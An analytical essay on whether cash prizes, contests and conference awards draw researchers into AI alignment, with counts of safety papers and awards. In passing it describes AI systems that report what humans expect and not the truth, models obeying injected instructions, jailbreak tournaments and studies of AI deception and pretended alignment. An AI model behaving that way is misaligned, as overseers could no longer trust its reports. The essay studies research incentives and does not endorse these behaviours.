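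Prestige costs a funder little, while paying scientists to change topics is expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded to NIH grants for research on subjects the agency had chosen, and found that getting a scientist to move even to a slightly different topic took a substantial amount of money. Myers estimated the amount in an earlier draft, whose abstract was reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change, required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

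Whether the scientist already worked on something similar mattered far more than the money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the research, reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Scientists have good reason to keep working on the same topics. Hill, Yin and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* (2025) reports that they analysed more than 25 million papers from a 45-year period, and that even the intense interest in Covid-19 did not make up for the penalty.

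These results make it unlikely that medals pulled many established scientists far from their earlier work. If $1 million a year leads to only a small change of direction, a prize that often carries no money probably doesn't lead to a large one. Most of the new entrants in the prize study were more likely beginners, who had little to give up, or researchers from neighboring topics. Jin and colleagues did find that newcomers to the fastest-growing prizewinning topics came from more varied backgrounds than newcomers to the matched topics, but the difference was only about 12 percent, even though these prizewinning topics had outgrown their matches more than fourfold.

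Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive, perhaps by enough to offset the extra cost of steering them. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the example in the model by Bergstrom, Foster and Song, where a larger reward attracted the weakest candidate.

### What to expect from a prize in alignment

On this evidence, the best design is a prize that honours recent work in one field and is judged by people whom that field respects. The amount of money matters less. A new prize can also become prestigious. Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, in *The “Missing Nobels”*, ranked the 99 most prestigious international science prizes and found that a third were first awarded after 2000. They also found that computer science has few such prizes for its size, so a new one would face less competition. But they screened roughly 2,700 prizes to find those 99,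 and most new prizes will not become that prestigious.

A prize should mostly attract students, along with researchers already working close to the winning topic. That favours Ruthenis's idea of promoting safety problems that suit machine-learning researchers' existing skills. A prize in abstract decision theory looks much less promising, even if the theory is important. A prize should also do more for a little-known safety topic than for a fashionable one, where it may mostly draw attention away from work close to the winner's.

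The effect would be modest even if every percentage in the prize study were causal. In the earlier example, 30 of 1,000 researchers work on safety. A 55 percent increase, the largest in the table, would raise that to about 46. That would be a very good result for a medal, but about 954 researchers would still be working on other topics.

Prizes may have a smaller effect on research topics in AI. A chemist who changes topics usually keeps the same kind of job at about the same salary, so a little extra recognition can be enough to prompt the change. AI companies offer capabilities researchers far more money and computing power than most prizes do. Prestige would have to make up for the loss of both, unless the companies also offered good jobs in safety. Prizes may therefore be better at moving people between safety topics, where the pay is similar, than at bringing them into safety.

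The ten-year window also suits alignment research poorly. In 2016 nobody had published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and many of the safety topics that a committee might now honour did not exist. Jin and colleagues could not have matched such topics on ten years of earlier growth. Machine-learning researchers publish and change subjects quickly, so they may respond to a prize sooner than chemists or biologists did. They may also move on before the larger gains in the table would have appeared.

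## Cash prizes for alignment research since 2017

In November 2017 two members of the LessWrong forum, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, offered $5,000 for new ideas about aligning AI that is smarter than humans. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded the prize and made the final decisions. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) said that no organization backed it. They would accept forum posts of any length, but nothing about the dangers of existing machine-learning systems. A winner could expect some money and Christiano's good opinion, but no recognition from computer science departments.

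Later organisers offered much larger sums, which donors can provide, but found prestige harder to supply because they have to earn it or gain it by association with someone who already has it.

### A prize that ran out of entrants

The first round of the AI Alignment Prize drew more than 40 entries, far more than the organisers had hoped. They tripled the payout to $15,000 and named six winners (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*). Four of the winners already worked at MIRI or the Foundational Research Institute, another small nonprofit. The top prize of $5,000 went to Scott Garrabrant of MIRI for a post on what goes wrong when someone optimizes a stand-in for their real goal.

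Garrabrant was already in the field, but he wrote that the post had sat in his drafts folder for months, about 20 percent finished, and that he probably wouldn't have completed it without the prize. Finishing it also got him writing in public. Another reader began working on alignment because of the contest and was confident that money wasn't the reason. They guessed that amateurs saw the prize as a sign that serious researchers wanted to hear from them.

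Then people stopped entering. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a summary on LessWrong, lists the entries and payouts for each round, and the last column here is the ratio of the two.

| Round | Entries | Paid out | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 40 | $15,000 | $375 |
| Early 2018 | 37 | $15,000 | $405 |
| Mid-2018 | 12 | $10,000 | $833 |
| Late 2018 | 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The average payout per entry rose more than fivefold while the number of entries fell by three quarters. If people had entered mainly for the money, the higher average payout should have brought some of them back.

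The organisers closed the prize after the fourth round. In the comments on *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, Slepnev wrote that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that a much bigger prize would mostly attract bad entries. "The real solution is offering more prestige," he wrote, "but that's hard." He added that fewer entries make winning less impressive, which leads to even fewer entries in the next round.

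Other commenters had their own explanations. One said the winning posts looked too polished to compete with. Another gave up because the winners were mostly people who would have done the work anyway. A third checked the list of awards and found no winner with a full-time job outside alignment. One winner objected that they had developed their prizewinning idea in five to ten hours a week, alongside coursework and research on designing molecules.

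The organisers had faced this complaint before, when a reader of *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners* saw no point in rewarding a 67-page paper that was already in the works. Someone replied that the long-term goal was a world where people who do good alignment work reliably have plenty of money. On that view, the prize is meant to change what other people expect, so it doesn't matter if the early winners would have done the work anyway. But people change their plans only if they believe the prize will still exist when they finish, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev never promised more than one round ahead.

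The prize had some lasting effects. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave the $7,500 first prize in the third round to Vanessa Kosoy for an essay setting out a mathematical research programme based on learning theory. Kosoy later said that without the prize the essay would probably have appeared much later or not at all. By 2023 the nonprofit ALTER was offering $50,000 for the best contribution to the same programme, as well as the possibility of a research job (*Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER*). The prize also brought a little prestige. CHAI, the Berkeley centre that Stuart Russell founded, published a news item when its former intern Alex Turner won in the last round (CHAI 2019).

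For $60,000 in total, Christiano got several good pieces of writing sooner than he would have otherwise, mostly from people already in or close to the field. That may well have been a bargain. But the prize failed to recruit ambitious outsiders, and Slepnev came to think that beginners need steady support and mentoring more than a contest.

### A puzzle that doubled as a job interview

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which opened its own contest in January 2022, when it had only two researchers. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest was mostly a way to find people ARC might hire. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

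ELK, short for "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows rather than what a human observer would believe. In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and make the camera show a fake picture of it. An AI that had learned to give the answers people expect would then report that the diamond was safe.

Entrants could win money without solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the known ways training methods could fail and offered $5,000 for any method that avoided all of them. A new and promising idea could earn up to $50,000.

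One winning idea, from Sam Marks, was to penalize an AI during training if its answers jump when the events it is asked about barely change. For example, a thief might make many attempts to slide a screen with a fake picture in front of a vault's camera, a little faster each time, until the screen goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The events in the vault barely change from one attempt to the next, so an honest AI's answers should barely change either, but an AI that reports what a human would believe will suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". ARC replied that an AI might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, so an honest AI's answers would jump too. The method failed, but it won a prize because ARC had needed a new objection to defeat it.

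The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported 197 proposals in *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won a $50,000 prize. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC. Some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to its researchers, but most explored approaches they had already considered.

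The contest conferred more prestige than the AI Alignment Prize had, at least among people who already followed alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explained the problem to the readers of a popular blog. One prizewinner, who had been on LessWrong for only about a month, commented on *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the award made them want to try harder. But several winners were already involved in alignment. Abram Demski and John Maxwell had both won the earlier prize, Victoria Krakovna worked on safety at DeepMind, and Thane Ruthenis wrote about the field's incentives that year. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had not been on the board.

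The award was an unreliable credential. ARC admitted that its standards had differed somewhat between the two halves of the contest and that failing to win did not consistently indicate a weak proposal. An employer who read that would put limited weight on the result. But the results mattered most to ARC itself, which had read the proposals. Jacob Hilton, who won for two proposals in the first round, later joined ARC, and Marks became a safety researcher at Anthropic. Hilton was already working at OpenAI, so the contest may have done more to introduce him to a new employer than to bring him into the field.

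### Prizes with a publication attached

In June 2022, a team based at New York University opened the Inverse Scaling Prize for finding important tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. The organisers thought such tasks might reveal cases where training teaches a model behaviour that people don't want. They offered a grand prize of $100,000 and smaller prizes totalling $150,000. To reach people well outside the alignment forums, they advertised through ACL's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize*, which went to researchers in language technology, and on LINGUIST List, a mailing list for linguists.

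An entry was a set of test questions, which made it much easier to judge than an essay. The organisers ran the questions on models of different sizes, including private ones from Anthropic, and a panel of anonymous reviewers chose the winners. In one winning task, the model had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", but larger models were more likely to write "fonder". In another, the user's text contained a new instruction that the model was supposed to ignore, and larger models were more likely to obey it.

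*Inverse Scaling Prize*, the announcement of the first round's winners, reported 43 submissions, and the total reached 99 by the end of the contest. The organisers gave 11 third prizes and nothing higher, so most of the advertised money went unspent. They wrote in *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* that they had not found a robust, long-term problem that would justify the grand prize, though they thought the winning tasks were useful for understanding language models. Some of the findings soon became outdated; for example, GPT-4 reversed the trend on one of the winning tasks in 2023.

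The Future Fund, a charity attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised the prize pool but collapsed along with FTX in November 2022, days after entries closed. Open Philanthropy gave $49,500 to support the contest.

But the organisers also included prizewinners among the authors when they wrote up the results in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which a forum prize could not offer. The paper was on the programme of ICLR in 2025. Several winners, such as Alisa Liu and Alexis Ross, were young researchers in language technology rather than alignment specialists. A share in a paper that colleagues will read and cite, and that stays on a CV after the contest is forgotten, is probably worth more to them than a third prize.

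The Alignment Awards, which opened in late 2022, returned to essay contests. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered $100,000 across two contests, one on how to stop an AI from learning a different goal from the one its trainers intended, and the other on how to build an AI that lets people shut it down. Students graded the essays blind and passed the best ones to a few senior researchers. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards research contest* reported 118 entries, seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000. Open Philanthropy had contributed $75,000.

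Sam Bowman, one of the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, said that the new contest might look very weird to machine-learning researchers. Someone who agreed said that it was really an essay contest, and that calling it a research contest might offend professional researchers. An organiser of the new contest replied that they wanted more people to think about the core problems, which nobody had yet made precise enough to mark objectively, and that they had not designed it for established researchers. The contest had some success at this. One entrant said it had forced them to read more about how complex alignment was, and one judge said that a paper's idea was new to him but that the paper did little to develop it. Neither remark is evidence that the award would impress anyone outside the field.

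### Benchmarks and corporate tournaments

In March 2024, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, made a much more conventional offer. *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement* asked for benchmarks that measure how safe AI systems are. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, supplied the $250,000, and entrants had 11 months. Machine-learning researchers already admire good benchmarks, so CAIS was asking them to apply a familiar kind of work to safety.

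In its newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, the Center for AI Safety reported nearly 100 submissions to a prize competition. Judges picked eight winners, awarding $50,000 each to three and $20,000 each to the other five. One of the top prizes went to AgentDojo, a test of how well AI agents do their jobs while under attack, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs. Another went to Cybench, by a team of Stanford students and professors.

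These winners publicized the prize. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* described it as national recognition, and Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition* called CAIS prestigious. Winners have reason to praise a prize they have won, but a Stanford press office was now treating a safety award as good news for the university. It is hard to imagine the office doing the same for a $2,000 prize from two forum members.

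It is less clear that SafeBench changed what anyone worked on. The AgentDojo team had already presented their work at NeurIPS in December 2024, more than two months before the competition closed. Researchers have good reason to build a benchmark that can get into NeurIPS even without a prize, because a paper there brings the credit that matters most in machine learning. The conference probably also gave the prize some of its prestige.

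Companies have also begun to run contests. In 2025 Amazon held a tournament for university teams on making AI coding assistants safe. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that attacking teams built automated systems to trick the models into unsafe behaviour, while defending teams tried to block them without making the models useless. Amazon used software and human experts to score the results, and penalised defenders whose models refused too much. Each team received $250,000 in sponsorship up front, plus computing credits. PurpCorn-PLAN, the winning defending team, received a further $250,000, according to UCSB. Students with no salary or computing budget can't afford to work for months on the chance of a prize. The other organisers had left entrants to deal with this problem, while Amazon solved it by funding every team from the start, although it was paying for security rather than alignment in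 the narrow sense.

### Who chooses the question

Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They treated prize competitions as one of four sites where that culture forms, along with forums and career advice, forecasting, and research papers. In their account, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They criticize the contests for reproducing sponsors' assumptions. The funder defines the problem, newcomers adopt that definition to win, and the number of entries then looks like evidence that the problem was well chosen.

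The early prizes fit this description fairly well. Mowshowitz and Slepnev ruled out work on the harms of existing systems. ARC told entrants which failures to worry about. A critic of the Alignment Awards, who also volunteered to join the panel, complained that two of the senior judges, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, belonged to a minority who thought alignment needed a scientific revolution. The critic wondered how less radical entries would fare.

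Sponsors have sometimes paid people to argue against them. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for essays that could change its views about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The contest drew 135 entries. There were two first prizes of $50,000. One went to an essay arguing that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who disputed a popular argument that AI systems would suddenly outgrow their alignment as humans had outgrown evolution's "goals". A second-place prize went to an essay that put the chance of AI systems pretending to be aligned below 1 percent.

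That answers the criticism that such sponsors reward only agreement, but not the criticism of their choice of question. A researcher who thought biased hiring software mattered more had nothing to enter. Every grant programme has this problem, but it is smaller when anyone can check the answer. A linguist who thought alignment was nonsense could have won the Inverse Scaling Prize, because anyone could check whether larger models did worse on the task.

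### Compared with prizes in other sciences

These prizes had the features associated with faster growth in the study by Jin, Ma and Uzzi. They rewarded recent work in a single field, and most required the work to be recent. But they lacked respected judges and were seldom repeated. The 405 prizes in that study were each awarded about seven times on average, while the AI Alignment Prize lasted four rounds and most of the others were single contests. A student choosing a thesis topic can't plan around a prize that will end before the thesis is finished.

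They also asked people to submit entries, whereas a traditional scientific prize goes to someone whose work other scientists already admire. In 2019, one of Slepnev's readers noticed this difference and suggested two separate prizes. One would be modeled on the famous prizes in other sciences, to raise the field's standing. The other would pay for any good enough piece of work, less any salary or grants the winner had already received for it. Prizes since then have mostly combined the two.

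Nobody has measured whether alignment topics grew faster because of these contests, and doing so now would be very hard because ChatGPT drew more attention to AI safety than any of them could have. It came out in November 2022, within a year of the ELK contest and a month after the Inverse Scaling Prize closed. The people who run prizes still seem unsure how well they work. *Manifund essay prize on EA funding*, by Austin, includes "When do prizes work?" among the problems it suggests for entrants to write about.

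### Prizes of millions or billions

All these sums are tiny next to what AI companies spend, so perhaps nobody has offered enough. Releasing powerful models to everyone lets many more people work on safety, but it also carries risks. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that reward programmes worth millions or even billions of dollars might attract those people without the risks of open release.

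Nobody appears to have acted on this proposal. The nearest attempt came a year before it, when the Future Fund (2022) offered up to $1.5 million for a single analysis that changed its mind about AI. The fund collapsed before it could award the money, and Open Philanthropy replaced the contest with a much smaller one. Large funders have mostly preferred grants, which pay for work in advance. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is funding 60 alignment projects that way.

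A billion-dollar prize for solving alignment would need judges who could recognize a solution, and ARC's contest worked partly because its judges did not have to recognize one. Paying for smaller, checkable advances would be easier, and if the payments came often enough, a productive researcher could live on them. One commenter suggested this to Slepnev in 2019, adding that organisers had not yet tried hard enough with money, which is still true. But a researcher living on prize money would also need computing power, colleagues and access to the best models, and a good job is a simpler way to get them.

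## Safety papers and awards at the main machine-learning conferences

Conference awards have most of what the alignment contests lacked. They are given every year, and researchers the field already respects choose the winners. The drawback for donors is that nobody outside the conference can found an award or set its criteria. That independence makes the programmes of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR a fair test of the current standing of safety research among machine-learning researchers in general.

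### What an acceptance is worth

Machine-learning researchers publish their main results at conferences rather than in journals. At ICLR, nearly every submission gets at least three reviews, and senior researchers called area chairs oversee the decisions. ICLR (2025) accepted 3,704 of 11,603 submissions, or 32 percent. A hiring committee that can't judge a paper on deception in language models can still see that ICLR accepted it and count the applicant's accepted papers.

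Research institutes also count their conference papers. Mila (2026), an AI institute in Montreal, advertised that its researchers had over 90 papers in the main conference at NeurIPS. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) advertised 110 papers, with 94 in the main conference and 16 at workshops. Employers also recruit at these conferences, and NeurIPS (2026) runs its own careers site.

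Some accepted papers receive further recognition. ICML accepted 6,352 papers in 2026, according to the Chinese technology report *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总* (陈, 2026). The conference named 536 of them "spotlights" (2.2 percent of all submissions) and selected 168 for talks (0.7 percent). Those percentages imply about 24,000 submissions. Only seven research papers, about one in every 3,400 submissions, won an award or an honourable mention.

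The three conferences' combined acceptances also rose from 2,701 papers in 2019 to 12,249 in 2025, so one acceptance now does less to help a graduate student stand out. Awards still help a great deal. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, justified their elaborate procedure by "the significant value associated with awards in our community". Some committee members wanted to honour more papers because there were so many submissions, but the committee settled on three.

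Established alignment researchers are not always so impressed. In an online discussion of whether to attend, one said that a huge fraction of conference papers would not replicate or would never be useful, and that the value was mostly in meeting people. The original poster replied that skipping the papers to see friends is high-status, so people probably do it more than they should.

### Counting the papers

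In 2026 a small research project used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort all 55,794 papers that the three conferences had accepted since 2019. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers as AI safety.

| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
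|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and ChatGPT is a more likely cause than any prize. Researchers wrote many of the 2024 papers during 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out. Anyone could now try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, and chatbot makers badly wanted to know how to stop it.

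Between 2023 and 2025, the yearly number of safety papers rose by 643 and the number of other papers rose by 4,987, so safety did not grow at the expense of other topics. In the model with two pools of credit, though, only the ratio matters, and it improved from one safety paper in every 66 accepted papers in 2023 to about one in 16 in 2025.

The share of papers about safety is an imperfect measure of how much credit the subject gets. If reviewers accept safety papers at the same rate as any others, the table mainly reflects how many people write them. Showing that reviewers had become more favorable to the subject would require comparing acceptance rates, which means classifying the rejected papers too. This would be feasible for at least one of the three conferences, because ICLR makes its rejected submissions public.

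The language model's judgement is another weak point. It never saw the body of a paper, and the line between safety and its neighbours, such as explainability, is blurry. A constant error rate could not produce a 25-fold rise in the share, but a change in vocabulary could produce part of it, if authors began to describe the same old work as safety. (How much of the work deserves the name is a separate problem.)

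Leaving out NeurIPS 2026 probably matters less. The three conferences have had similar shares, and NeurIPS comes last in the year, so including it would more likely raise the 2026 figure than lower it.

The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts, where a large part of safety research appears. A student who learned about safety only from the proceedings would therefore hardly know that some subjects existed. Interpretability is the biggest topic in the proceedings, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. There are 34 papers on scheming and deception, nine on control (trying to stop an AI from doing damage even if it is misaligned) and five on "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them).

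### Who wrote them

The project also searched the author affiliations and acknowledgements in the full texts for links to safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, and a language model checked each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the project could retrieve had one.

The number of linked papers grew thirtyfold, from 5 to 150, while the number without a link grew from 4 to 804. Papers without a link account for about 85 percent of the increase. The search missed an estimated one in ten affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the number of linked papers only to about 167.

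Within the tracked group, MATS, a fellowship programme, led 48 papers over the whole period, Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42, though the project credited papers to Mila more generously than to companies. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers and the next most-thanked philanthropic funder in 10.

By 2026, most people publishing safety papers at these conferences had no visible tie to any of the organisations that built the field. They are more relevant to the question of prestige than researchers with such ties, because nobody was obviously paying them to care about alignment. They must have had other reasons, and professional credit is a plausible one.

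Prestige is not the only possible reason researchers write safety papers. Some may have moved into safety because capabilities research had become too expensive, and would have done so even if safety had gained no prestige. A professor who can't afford to train a leading language model can still attack a small one or study its internals.

It is also hard to say how much credit the field's founders deserve for the newcomers. The researcher who posted about attending conferences had a vague impression that mainstream researchers were one to five years behind the alignment forums on conceptual questions and kept rediscovering topics from them. They almost never cited the forum posts, sometimes because it was convenient to call an idea new, but often because they did not know the posts existed. If that is right, the forum authors lost credit for their ideas, and the newcomers came for reasons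 other than admiration for the old community.

Because of these findings, the people who did the count think field-builders should now worry more about the quality and relevance of safety research than about the number of papers and researchers.

### Citations

After a paper is published, citations are its authors' next source of credit. The Emerging Technology Observatory tracks English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024. Articles with an American author averaged 48 citations, those with a Chinese author 36, and those with an Indian author 13. Over the same period, the number of articles grew by 66 percent in the United States, 365 percent in China and 1,481 percent in India.

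ETO must be using a very broad definition of safety. The 11,829 American articles are 21 percent of its total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The three conferences accepted only 585 safety papers in the same years. Many of ETO's articles will have appeared elsewhere, but that alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

Citations are also very uneven. ETO gives separate figures for a smaller group of articles, apparently the most cited ones. The 1,643 American articles in this group average 235 citations. If they are the most cited, about 14 percent of the American articles received roughly two thirds of the citations. Articles from famous institutions tend to be cited more. Carnegie Mellon averaged 90 citations over 646 articles and Microsoft 100 over 326, while the Technical University of Munich averaged 28 over 340. Papers from famous institutions could be cited more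 because of the institutions' reputation, which would be an example of Merton's Matthew effect, or the papers may be better.

These averages don't show whether safety work earns researchers more citations than capabilities work. AI papers in general collect a lot of citations, so an average of 48 may not be unusual. The useful comparison would be with capabilities papers from the same year and the same kind of institution.

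### How the award committees chose

*Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML narrowed thousands of papers to seven. The four programme chairs first picked 53 candidates using reviewers' scores and area chairs' nominations, making sure that each of the conference's eight subject areas was represented. Then they read the papers and kept 22, looking for quality, staying power, interest beyond a small subcommunity and a mix of topics.

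A separate committee of 11 researchers received the 22 papers without the authors' names. Two members read each paper, and the whole committee discussed any that either reader wanted to honour. The committee could have honoured all 22, but chose two outstanding papers and five honourable mentions.

Both outstanding papers were about diffusion models, which generate text or images by gradually removing noise. *The Flexibility Trap* concerns language models that can write words in any order, and *High-Accuracy Sampling for Diffusion Models and Log-Concave Distributions* is mathematical theory. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a safety paper on whether training a model against a lie detector makes it honest, received one of the honourable mentions. Its co-author Adam Gleave was already established in the field as a co-founder of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The citation praised the paper's value to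 alignment but objected that its talk of honesty and deception "can appear somewhat anthropomorphic".

ICLR was stricter. Its committee started with 36 candidates. Area chairs had flagged 20 papers and 17 had very high review scores, with one paper on both lists. Each of the 12 committee members took three papers, asked specialists for their opinions, and could normally advance at most one. Seven members advanced none, which left five papers, and the conference honoured three after a vote.

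None of the three papers ICLR honored was about safety in the usual sense. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* is a theory paper, and *The Polar Express* is about an algorithm for training networks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* is about language models becoming less reliable over a long exchange, which a broad definition of safety might include.

One of the ten papers that ICML and ICLR honoured in 2026 was a safety paper. Ten accepted papers drawn at random would include about 0.8 safety papers on average (10 × 0.083). One is the nearest whole number, but a sample of ten is very weak evidence. Random draws would produce no safety papers 42 percent of the time, exactly one 38 percent of the time, and two or more 20 percent of the time. Chance would become an unlikely explanation for a lack of safety papers only after about 35 awards in a row had gone to papers on other topics.

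*Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* won one of ICLR's three outstanding-paper awards in 2025. It examines how easily attackers can undo a model's safety training. NeurIPS honoured seven papers that year, on subjects such as the theory of diffusion models, but none was mainly about alignment.

NeurIPS announced its 2026 winners as its main meeting opened in Sydney in December. 网易's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026) lists four best papers from the main track, on learning theory, training models to reason, comparing the internal representations of neural networks, and surveying wildlife. The paper on representations is close to interpretability, but it is about a general way to compare networks, not safety.

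| Awards | Papers honoured | On safety | Expected from safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| ICLR 2026 | 3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| ICML 2026 | 7 | 1 | 0.6 |
| NeurIPS 2026 (best papers only) | 4 | 0 | 0.3 |

The last row assumes that NeurIPS has the same share of safety papers as the other two conferences. Over all five rounds, safety papers won two of the 27 awards, about as many as expected from their share of papers.

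Safety papers seem to have done better in the awards at ICML 2024. One attendee counted about a third of its best papers as relevant to safety or alignment, in a year when safety made up 4.2 percent of accepted papers. The clearest case is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two years earlier, a commenter on Ruthenis's essay had thought machine-learning researchers underrated debate as a technique. Other winners, such as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which is about security, are relevant only under a loose definition of safety.

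So far, the evidence suggests that award committees treat safety like any other subject. That would have been hard to imagine in 2015, but it gives ambitious researchers no special reason to switch to safety. In the two-pools model, researchers stop switching when both fields offer the same credit per person, and each field's share of awards would then match its share of papers. Getting more researchers to switch would require committees to favour safety, which they have no obvious reason to do.

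### An award for criticising alignment

ICML also has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a result. In 2026 the track's top award went to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. 程 (2026), in *ICML放榜！清华阿里拿下最高奖，谷歌DeepMind再封经典*, identifies its authors as Sarah Ball, a doctoral student in Munich, and Phil Hackemann, an independent researcher on AI governance. They argue that people in power can use alignment techniques to censor information and steer public opinion.

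An alignment researcher could easily take this as a rebuke. 钟 (2026) read it that way in *ICML 2026大奖公布*, writing that a top conference was telling the whole alignment community to stop and think about who uses its tools and how.

The award doesn't represent the view of the whole conference, because although area chairs nominated papers, the two chairs of the position track, Dale Schuurmans and Jerry Zhu, made the choice. They wanted papers on important, neglected issues, with good evidence and a practical call to action. Their honourable mention went to a paper that accuses deepfake researchers of neglecting the victims of fake sexual images. Both of the papers they honoured criticised a research community, so they may not have been singling out alignment.

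In their citation, Schuurmans and Zhu praised the paper for challenging the "comfortable assumption held by some of us that we are a force for good", and called value alignment the main tool "we build" to keep AI from doing harm. They wrote as though alignment belonged to machine learning as a whole. In 2015, the field had so few results that nobody would have bothered to warn that governments might misuse them.

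On balance, the award looks more like a sign that alignment has become an accepted research topic than a sign of disapproval. But the accepted work is a set of techniques for making chatbots do what their owners want, and people can admire or fear those techniques without believing that AI might escape human control. A student could also conclude from the award that criticising alignment is a good way to win a prize.

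### Safety and ethics

Researchers who worry about harm from AI have tended to split into two communities, although the chairs wrote of one. Safety researchers mostly study how to control very capable systems, while ethics researchers study bias, accountability and the harm that existing systems do to people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how far apart the two communities are.

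Roytburg and Miller gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both, judging by their keywords. They then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set, and found that 83.1 percent of the links joined authors in the same category.

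Other numbers in the study make the split look less severe. Just over half of the authors in the network had a mixed record. The same-kind figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers, so authors with mixed records must somehow account for the higher overall figure. The top 1 percent of authors carried 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two camps, but this reliance on a few people was nearly as strong, at 53 percent, when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

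Their most interesting test measured how many pairs of authors were connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. Of the pairs with one author from each camp, 16.9 percent were connected, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the labels made no difference, so there is a real gap. Yet only 15 percent of pairs of ethics researchers were connected, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The study also ignores citations, so two people could read each other's work for years and still count as unconnected.

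Even a modest split between ethics and safety researchers affects how much prestige an award carries, because prestige depends on the audience. Some ethics researchers hold that attention to speculative catastrophes takes talent and money away from people whom AI already harms, so they see a prize for safety as a loss. Some engineers find calls for justice or inclusion hard to translate into changes to a model, which probably helps safety research at conferences whose reviewers like results that others can check.

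If many of the new safety authors would otherwise have written about fairness, the growth in safety papers took few people away from capabilities research, and its counterfactual effect is smaller than the paper counts in the table suggest.

### Tracks and venues for safety

Conference organisers who want more papers on a subject can create a special track for it. AAAI, another large AI conference, ran one on AI alignment in 2025. Organisers can send a track's papers to reviewers who know the subject, which should help with work as hard to judge as MIRI's was. A track also puts the word "alignment" in the call for papers, where students will see it when deciding what to submit.

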